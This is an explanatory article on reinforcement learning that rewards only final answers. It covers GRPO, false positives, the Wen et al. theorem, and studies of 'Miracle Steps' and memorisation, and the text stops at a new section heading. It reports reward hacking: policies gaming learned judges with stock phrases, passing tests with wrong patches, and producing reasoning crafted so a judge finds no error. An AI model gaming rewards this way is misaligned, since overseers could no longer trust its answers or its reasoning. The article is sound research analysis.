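# Reward hacking and hallucination when reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer

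## How a model is trained on final answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, often at great length, before answering. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the most common version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method scored responses with a learned model of human preferences, and *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a checking function.

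Training on final answers is very effective at making those answers more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that it raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Critics object that rewarding the final answer also reinforces whatever came before it, including invented steps, made-up facts, confident guesses and, in models that take images, descriptions of things not in the picture. Many of them want developers to score the reasoning as well. Defenders reply that answer rewards improve reasoning on average, and that models can exploit scores for reasoning too. Much of the disagreement is about what happens in a single training step.

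### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 responses to each, 512 in total, with some randomness so that they differed. A short template specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In mathematics, the final answer also had to be in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could find it. A compiler and a set of test cases checked the answers to programming problems.

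The program extracts the answer, compares it with a stored reference and returns a reward of 1 or 0. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the tags properly. That concerns layout, and DeepSeek put no constraint on what the reasoning contained.)

Next the algorithm converts rewards into advantages. A response's advantage measures how much better it scored than the other responses to the same question, and its sign decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. Much of the research on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

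A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation. Earlier algorithms trained a second large model to predict how well a response ought to do. GRPO uses the group's own average as the benchmark, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

Suppose the question is to find the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4. (Real training questions are much harder.) The policy writes eight responses, and two of them end in 12, the right answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other six has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

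These values depend on how hard the question is for the current policy. If only one of the eight responses were correct, it would get +2.65. If seven were correct, each would get +0.38 and the one failure would get −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Some recent work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The triangle example would then give +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs as before.

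The last stage changes the model's weights. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token in a response, the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would make that token more probable, given everything before it, and multiplies the change by the advantage. Under a final-answer reward, every token in a response gets the same multiplier, such as +1.73 for a correct response. Most versions limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and many also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers new questions and the process repeats, as it did 10,400 times in training R1-Zero.

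### What the answer check leaves out

One of the two correct responses in the triangle example might run as follows: the area is half the base times the height, 6 × 4 = 24, and half of 24 is 12. The other might run like this:

> The area of a triangle is its base times its height. 6 × 4 = 12. So the area is 12.

Its first two sentences are both false. The formula omits the factor of one half, which doubles the result, and the multiplication gives 6 × 4 as 12 instead of 24, which halves it. The errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. The program compares 12 with 12 and returns 1, so every token of the wrong formula gets +1.73, the same as the tokens of the correct formula.

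Conversely, training can penalize correct steps. One of the six failures might state the right formula, multiply correctly and then write that half of 24 is 14. Its correct lines get −0.58 along with the mistake. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this penalty on correct steps as a reason researchers have looked for finer-grained rewards.

Errors that cancel out like this are presumably rare, but lucky guesses can be common. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning the model writes before it. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of mathematical and engineering solutions, points out that a checker that sees only the final result cannot catch this, whether it is a set of rules or another language model. Training may still favour sound reasoning overall,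 if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward depends on the intermediate reasoning. Training with process rewards is called process supervision. The grader may score the reasoning step by step or as a whole, and is often a trained model called a process reward model (PRM). *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO that used a PRM to score every step. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so different parts of one response could get different advantages.

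A response with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning is a false positive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in this sense for solutions that automatic grading gets wrong. Engineers who study answer checkers also use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The triangle response is a false positive only in the first sense, because the checker accepted a correct answer. Counting false positives in the first sense requires checking the reasoning separately. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) does this with two measures. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one mistake.

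Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because the update rule reinforces whatever scored well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to compression. Developers care about many things, but the reward reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can both receive a reward of 1.

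Whether a false positive counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. It doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number 12, but it does matter to a maths tutor, because the student will read the formula. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in RLVR rewards, that the intended reward is "already a choice", and that a correct answer from flawed steps becomes an error once the developer means to reward valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the reward makes performance on the true goal worse, so a few lucky guesses would not be enough.

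### Four failures that share a name

"Hallucination" usually means fluent content that is false or unsupported. This definition covers at least four different failures, and papers on reasoning models do not always specify which one is meant. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, treat both invented facts and logical errors as hallucination within a few lines.

An invalid reasoning step is a mistake in the working, such as 6 × 4 = 12. A competent reader can find it from the problem and the reasoning trace alone. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the solver could not reach the right answer after it without going back.

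A trace may contain a false factual claim even when its logic is valid. It might state that Canberra has been Australia's seat of government since 1901 (parliament moved there in 1927) and reason correctly from that date. To catch the error, the grader needs outside evidence. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, split the trace into sentences and had a language model compare each one with passages from a source such as Wikipedia. A sentence scored 1 if the evidence entailed it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 if it did neither. Many sentences score 0, including the "Wait" that reasoning models often write partway through a trace.

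The third failure is answering confidently without any basis for the answer. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday names a date. The date will occasionally be right, so checking it against the facts does not always reveal the failure. A fair test has to let the model abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, and measure both how often it abstains and how often it errs when it answers. Uesato and colleagues' best system got 12.7% of its final answers wrong. When they let it abstain on 30% of questions, the error rate fell to 2.7%.

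Last, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, may describe something that an image does not support. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) sets out RLVR for such models. The loop is the one above with an image added to the question: the model writes its reasoning, boxes an answer, and gets a binary reward for a match. If a bar in a chart stands at 30 and the reasoning gives it as 40, every later calculation can be correct, and only a comparison with the image will reveal the error. The misreading lacks grounding, the usual word for the support that a statement has in the image or in a given source.

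One response can fail in several of these ways, but a test for one failure can easily miss another. For example, a grader that sees only text will accept a valid argument based on a misread chart. The remedies may also differ. Improving a model's arithmetic does not teach it to say "I don't know", or vice versa. So a claim that some kind of training "reduces hallucination" means little unless readers know which failures the study measured.

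### Why developers use outcome rewards anyway

The obvious reason to reward only the final answer is cost. To train their PRM, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Outcome labels for the same kind of problem needed no human judgments, because the problems came with answers that a program could check. A stored answer can also be reused to grade every response to that problem, from any model, while a step label applies only to one step of one solution. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls outcome rewards "cheap and scalable" where a checker exists, but warns that they are sparse, with a single number at the end for hundreds of tokens.

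Developers can avoid human labels by estimating the value of a step automatically, but this takes extra computation. Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points, had the model continue four times from each cut, and used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate how promising the solution was at that point. A segment earned credit if it raised the estimate. The continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated, so within the same token budget this method made 50 updates while plain GRPO made 584. With the same number of updates, the step rewards finished 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO. They finished 14.3 points behind with equal tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time.

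Those figures come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the study's other models were small too. More importantly, Singh and colleagues scored final answers. Their result is strong evidence that this kind of step reward is a poor way to improve accuracy at that scale, but someone who wants sound reasoning for its own sake would also need to know the trace error.

The other main argument is that a rule-based check of an answer is hard to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because the model had written the answer in an unexpected form. Learned graders recognise more of those variants, and having a small language model recheck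 rejected answers raised average test scores from 55.0 to 57.3. Graders with extra training for the job did better on a fixed test set but were easier to hack once a policy was training against them, and some accepted empty characters or garbled text.

A checker that sometimes rejects good answers slows training and may lower scores by a few points. Accepting a kind of bad answer that the policy can learn to produce can do far more damage, because GRPO amplifies whatever earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which stock opening phrases could earn a reward from a language-model judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". DeepSeek kept learned graders, including PRMs, out of R1-Zero's training, citing reward hacking.

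*VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine the two kinds of reward, describes outcome rewards as hard to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", but for software it often isn't. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Mathematics with short numerical answers is close to the best case for an outcome reward, but even there the checker checks only the final number, not the reasoning behind it.

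## When a final-answer reward strengthens unsound reasoning

A response that reaches the right answer by luck earns the same reward as one that reasons soundly. But if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, training on answers alone should favour it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their theorem is probably the best defence of outcome rewards so far. They published a revised version of the paper under the same title in 2026, with more experiments.

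### The theorem

Take all the responses a model might write to one question and sort them by whether the reasoning is sound. Let p be the share with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound response ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Since rewards are 1 or 0, the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound response earns α on average. Under GRPO its expected advantage is therefore (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For an unsound response it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

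- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, no matter how rare sound reasoning is at the start. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with every update.

They call the assumption that α exceeds β the "Logic Prior", and justify it by the knowledge and logic that a model gains from pretraining on a vast body of text. They also assume that each group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true values.

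Group size matters most when sound reasoning is rare. If 2% of responses are sound, a group of 16 contains no sound response 72% of the time, and any response the update then reinforces is unsound. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses an idealised model to show that training on finite samples can converge on a wrong approach before any of the rare correct solutions are sampled.

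For example, let p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Out of 100 responses, 20 are sound and 18 of those are right. The other 80 are unsound, and 24 of those are right. The mean reward is 0.42 and σ is √(0.42 × 0.58), or about 0.4936. Sound responses have an expected advantage of about +0.97 and unsound ones about −0.24, consistent with the theorem.

Those are averages, though. Every response with a right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.42)/0.4936 ≈ +1.18, whatever its reasoning, and 24 of the 42 rewarded responses (57%) are unsound. Unsound reasoning has a negative average advantage only because its 56 failures get −0.85 each. The two sound responses that made a mistake at the end also get −0.85. *FaithRL* (2026) calls right answers from unsound reasoning "lucky guesses" and wrong answers from sound reasoning "incidental failures". The critics are therefore right that this update makes each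 false positive more likely, but Wen and colleagues are also right that unsound reasoning as a whole has a negative expected advantage.

The algebra works for any division of responses into two kinds, not just sound and unsound. In the 2025 version, Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short responses. If long responses are right more often, length has a positive expected advantage, which is how they explain why R1-Zero's responses grew during training. Training can strengthen a bad habit in the same way if the habit tends to accompany right answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may keep biases from pretraining that lead to the right answer by coincidence, in which case α may not exceed β and training may reinforce the bias. They suspect that this caused R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing.

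*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of unreliable rewards, finds a similar threshold in J, a number that measures how well the reward separates good responses from bad ones. A perfect checker has J = 1. If J is below zero, training drives accuracy to zero.

### How far sound reasoning can rise

The theorem gives the direction of one update for given values of α and β. Training also changes α and β. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall, which would widen the gap between them and speed up learning, but they do not prove this.

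A simple illustration, which is not from their paper, shows how it could fail to happen. Suppose that training does nothing except reweight complete responses according to their rewards. All rewarded responses then grow at the same rate, and all unrewarded ones shrink at the same rate. Starting from the worked example:

| Growth of rewarded responses relative to unrewarded ones | Right answers | Sound reasoning | α | β |
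|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 42% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 times | 88% | 38% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 100 times | 99% | 42% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Without limit | 100% | 43% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share of responses with sound reasoning rises at every stage, as the theorem requires, but stops at 18/42, or about 43%. Here β rises instead of falling, because training removes the unsound responses that reach wrong answers and keeps those that reach right ones. The unsound share of right answers stays at 57% throughout training. By the end, every response earns the reward, so the model learns nothing more from the question.

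A real network uses the same weights to answer every question, so an update that makes a response to one question more likely also changes its responses to others. In the triangle example, a model that learns to write "half the base times the height" will probably write it for other triangles too, where it is still correct. The false formula led to the right answer only because a second error canceled it, so it would usually fail on the next triangle. Training reinforces a method on every question where it leads to the right answer, and sound methods are more likely than lucky errors to work on many questions.

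Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats the policy as a mixture of strategies shared across all questions. Training multiplies the weight of each strategy by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all the questions and τ is the amount of training. Suppose the model uses sound reasoning 20% of the time, with a success rate of 0.9, and guesses 80% of the time, with a success rate of 0.3. The odds of sound reasoning start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of exp(0.6τ), so its share approaches 100% as training continues, compared with the 43% that the same starting figures gave earlier.

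Training that reinforces particular responses keeps those that were right by luck, while training that reinforces general strategies eventually eliminates guessing because it fails on other questions. Real networks presumably fall between the two, and the theorem doesn't determine where. Wen and colleagues note that the theorem explains optimisation on the training questions but guarantees nothing about generalisation.

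Sharing also creates a trade-off between questions. Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some questions that no other strategy can, any update that raises average accuracy must lower accuracy on at least one question. If a sound method is slow and only a few hard problems need it, training could replace it with one that does better on the rest.

### When a shortcut beats a derivation

The theorem sorts responses by whether their completed reasoning is sound. A model still writing its first sentence can try to derive the answer, but it can't ensure that the derivation will be sound.

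Suppose that half of a model's responses attempt a derivation and the other half take a shortcut, such as guessing from the form of the question. Derivations succeed half the time, and the rest contain a mistake and end in a wrong answer. The shortcut gets the right answer 60% of the time. (This is again an illustration, with invented numbers.) Out of 100 responses:

- 25 are sound derivations with right answers
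- 25 are failed derivations with wrong answers
- 30 are shortcuts with right answers
- 20 are shortcuts with wrong answers

The Logic Prior holds easily because sound responses are always right (α = 1), while only 30 of the 75 unsound responses are (β = 0.4). Sound responses have an expected advantage of +0.90 and unsound ones −0.30. But all 50 derivations begin similarly, and only half succeed, so the opening of a derivation has an average advantage of −0.10, compared with +0.10 for the opening of a shortcut. If the model gets no better at carrying out derivations, it will gradually stop attempting them, and accuracy will rise from 55% to 60% while sound reasoning falls from 25% of responses to none.

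So sound reasoning can have a positive expected advantage at every update and still become rarer. The theorem's inequalities are correct, but concluding from them that p rises also requires assuming that the update can favour sound responses without also favouring failed attempts that begin the same way.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out the equivalent condition for single steps. Their "task-advantage ratio" is the chance of a right final answer if the model takes a given step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Training reinforces the step if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if below 1. In the example above, attempting a derivation has a ratio of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

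They also prove that a model can get stuck in this way even on a trivial task. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model must write two more digits. Writing 1 and then 1 always earns the reward. Writing 2 and then 2 earns it only when the prompt was 1, which is half the time, and mixed pairs always fail. If the untrained model writes a 1 less than a third of the time at each step, training converges on writing 2 twice. Above a third, it converges on writing 1 twice. This happens because a first 1 earns the reward only if a second 1 follows. A model that rarely writes 1 usually follows a first 1 with a 2 and fails, so starting with 1 earns it less on average than starting with 2.

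Barzilai and colleagues also show that if the correct step has a clear advantage at every point, training finds the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates it needs grows only with the square of the sequence's length. They expect most real reasoning problems to meet this condition, since a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. That seems reasonable for mathematics in general, but there are at least three situations in which training could favor a shortcut.

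A final-answer reward can strengthen unsound reasoning when answers are easy to guess, as on yes-or-no questions or multiple-choice questions where the model can rule out some options. On questions about images, the wording may give the answer away. Shortcuts are much less effective when the answer is a long program that has to pass many tests.

A final-answer reward can also strengthen unsound reasoning when the model has memorised the answer. Recalling the answer can be more reliable than working it out, and the reasoning then has no effect on the reward. In one response that Wen and colleagues reproduce, an untrained model set up a geometry problem from the 2024 AIME with a wrong formula, skipped the final calculation and still gave the right answer, 104, which looks more like recall than luck. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini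 and colleagues, 2026) found that in 19 of 40 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning as training went on.

The third is when the derivation is long. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step derivation 59% of the time, slightly less often than the shortcut in the example succeeds. Training can reduce this disadvantage, because successful derivations reinforce the steps in them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that when the success rate of each step rises from 30% to 70%, the success rate of five steps rises from about 0.2% to 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems closely tracked the product of the accuracies on the separate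 steps.

A derivation that at first succeeds less often than the shortcut can come to succeed more often if the model improves at it before giving it up. Mixing in easier questions should help, because derivations succeed more often on them.

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) give a newer defence of outcome rewards and report an experiment that limits it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but they prove that with large groups it credits each token, on average, by how much that token raised the chance of a right answer. So even without a process reward, a step that rules out many wrong answers gets more credit than a step that rules out one. But a false statement can also earn credit if it makes a right answer more likely.

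They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about strings of digits. Each prompt contained a short function and an output, and the model had to find two different inputs that would produce that output. It could work backwards through the function or try whole strings until it found ones that worked. Trying every string is a valid method, so the experiment tests which strategy training selects, not whether the reasoning is sound. On new functions no harder than the training ones, the model worked backwards 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set, where inputs and outputs differed in length, mostly because the model kept listing strings until it ran out of tokens.

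So the model's learned preference for a good strategy did not fully carry over to harder questions. Pang and Wang largely fixed this without changing the reward. They made half of the training puzzles single-solution ones, where working backwards has a bigger advantage, and the model then worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets. If that result extends to ordinary mathematics, developers could avoid some shortcuts by choosing better training questions.

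### The experiment on competition problems

Wen and colleagues designed their main experiment to answer a criticism of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that Yue and colleagues made in 2025. Yue and colleagues measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses to a question has the right answer. They reported that RLVR usually raises Pass@1, but that the base model catches up as K grows and eventually overtakes the trained model. They took this to mean that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but lose some that it could previously reach.

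Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K counts lucky answers, which become likely with enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

They also give real examples, including a 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrote that the rhombus must be a square, which is false, and then put the crossing point somewhere other than the origin. Its equation still gave 480, the correct answer.

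Their alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If a model writes G responses to a question and D of them meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K)/(G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K responses drawn from the G include none of the D good ones. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of D.

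The trained model was DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from the base model Qwen2.5-32B using a variant of GRPO and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning. They ran it three times on each response and reported results for responses that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

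The base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to K = 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the result. The gap was smaller on two easier problem sets, because the base model could solve most of the problems properly given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

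The strength of this evidence depends on the judge's accuracy. At large K, even a small rate of wrongly accepted solutions matters, because one acceptance is enough. Suppose that the base model never solves a problem soundly but reaches the right answer by luck in 20 of 1,024 attempts, and that the judge accepts 10% of unsound solutions. At least one of the 20 will pass 88% of the time. Such errors would raise the base model's score, because it had many lucky answers, and so make the measured gap too small. Requiring all three readings to pass would cut the 88% to 2% if the errors were independent. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because a model rereading the same text will probably repeat some of its mistakes.

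Wrongly rejected solutions could have the opposite effect. The judge was told to look for missing steps, so it might reject a valid solution that skips some. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many models are too harsh as judges and object to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. If the base model writes less complete solutions than the trained one, part of the gap could be a difference in style. Wen and colleagues checked for this by reading difficult cases in which a model had a few right answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. Their check doesn't rule out errors that the judge missed in the trained model's solutions, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge "cannot identify any error". The judge wasn't used in training, though, so training didn't directly reward the model for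 fooling it. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Two further results do not rely on the judge. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate reasoning from different stages of training, and copies that imitated later reasoning got more AIME answers right. This shows that the reasoning became more useful as training material, but not necessarily more sound. In programming, where lucky answers are rare, two trained models still outperformed their starting point on ordinary Pass@K at large K. But a similar pair of models in mathematics showed no clear gap at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. The starting model there had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and Wen and colleagues suspect that it could gain little more from answer rewards except consistency. The finding that training extends what a model can soundly solve in mathematics therefore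 rests on one pair of models and two years of one contest.

In the same paper, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and had the judge check the reasoning throughout. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first updates, which the pure reweighting model cannot explain. After 400 steps, the model got almost every response right on most training questions, so those questions no longer produced a usable advantage to drive further improvement, even though the median share of sound reasoning among right answers was only about 0.7.

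Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy rose steadily during training, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%, according to a 32-billion-parameter judge model. Pure reweighting predicts a constant share. The two experiments used different models and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But in both experiments, a substantial minority of the solutions that earned the full reward still contained errors late in training, and the reward provided no training signal to correct them.

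## Correct answers from unsound or unused reasoning

A response that earns the full reward can be unsound because some of its steps are false. Its steps can also be sound but make no difference, if the model would have given the same answer without them. For example, a model might recall from its training data that the answer to the triangle question is 12, then write a valid derivation that it didn't need. Another model might get 12 by following the false formula. A careful reader can find a false step, but can't tell from reading alone whether the answer depended on the written steps. To find out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes too.

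### How flawed reasoning reaches right answers

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people look for the false steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, using an outcome reward. The trained model then wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and two standard test sets, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

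Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four doctoral students with advanced mathematical training then judged the solutions themselves, sorted the false positives by type and described any that didn't fit the draft. They discarded five problems, four of them because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence. The final list has six types:

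| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0. The solution is x = 2, so no harm follows. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification. | 21 |
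| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The largest possible triangle happens to be. | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. | 15 |

Some of these are much worse than others. An examiner might take off one mark for dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero, but would give no marks for crossing out the sixes. Excluding the two mildest types (neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance) leaves 82 of the 131 cases.

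An answer that is correct by coincidence can be hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a complete round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return a point to where it started.

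Several flaws can also occur together. On a problem about two unknown functions, the model failed twice, then abruptly stated the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and declared it the solution for every n.

When Yuan and colleagues compared the annotators with an AI judge, the annotators classed 152 of the trained model's 403 right answers (38%) as false positives, somewhat more than the 131 in the breakdown by type. The rate was much higher on harder problems. For this model and a second one trained on a different reward, the combined rate was 14% on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

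The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, made it possible to check far more solutions. Standard Pass@N is the same as Pass@K, while Verified Pass@N also requires the judge to approve the reasoning, as CoT-Pass@K does. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the standard score was about 58% and the verified score was 26.7%, or roughly 17 and 8 of the 30 problems. The verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts while the standard score kept rising, so the later attempts mostly added correct answers reached by luck.

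The judge flagged 185 of the 403 correct answers as having flawed reasoning, but the annotators considered 41 of those (22%) sound. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' claim that it makes "very few spurious accusations". It missed only 8 of the 152 real false positives, so it overstates how common flaws are, at 46% instead of 38%. These false accusations probably don't explain the plateau, though. If the model could solve a problem soundly, 1,024 attempts would usually include several sound solutions, and the judge would have to reject all of them. That could still happen if the solutions all omitted the same step and the judge rejected them for it.

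### Whether the model remembered the answer

Yuan and colleagues suspected that Miracle Steps occurred when the model had memorised an answer and wrote it down because it could not complete the derivation. To test this, they made the model answer without any working. They used beam search, which searches for a model's most probable outputs, to collect 64 candidate answers to each problem, and checked whether the right one was among them. The right answer appeared for between 33% and 73% of samples, depending on the test set. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

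A model that can produce the answer with no working may not have needed the working it wrote, so we would expect the higher figure for Miracle Steps if the model had memorised the answers. But when the answer is a small whole number, a model that has never seen the problem could include it in 64 guesses just by listing likely candidates. It could also solve an easy problem without writing anything down. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge such alternatives and call the link to memorisation correlational. If the comparison uses only the 21 annotated Miracle Steps, a 20-point difference is about four responses and could be due to chance.

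Removing part of the question is a stronger test of memory than removing the working. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, so it had probably seen them before. On a newer test set, the figures were 0% and 2%.

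Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the same test on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Yuan and colleagues started from. Given the first 40% of a problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 35% of AMC 2023 problems and 27% of AIME 2024 problems, but for none of the AIME 2025 problems. The model had therefore memorised some of the questions used in the Miracle Steps study. This makes recall a plausible source of Miracle Steps, although the evidence doesn't connect any particular Miracle Step to a memorised problem.

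Memorised answers do not always come with bad reasoning. Of the test sets that Tu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-4B-Base did best on truncated problems from MATH-500, answering 43% correctly from the first 80% of the text. Yet the annotators found the lowest rate of false positives on problems from that set. MATH-500 problems are easier, so the model could presumably derive most of the answers it might also have remembered.

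### The same test on stronger models

Yuan and colleagues also gave 32 problems to four leading models of September 2025. They selected the problems for producing false positives. The outcome-trained 4B model had found the right answer to each one at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning. Each of the stronger models answered each problem once, and people judged the results:

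| Model | Right answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These percentages are presumably much higher than the rates on ordinary problems. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess and may have raised its count. Still, the problem wasn't confined to small models, although GPT-5, the strongest model, did much better. It solved 25 of the 32 problems soundly, and the 4B model had solved none of them soundly.

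One of the problems is to find how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is one. A sound solution would show that the left side is never smaller than the right, and that they are equal only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found that pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and concluded there were no more.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

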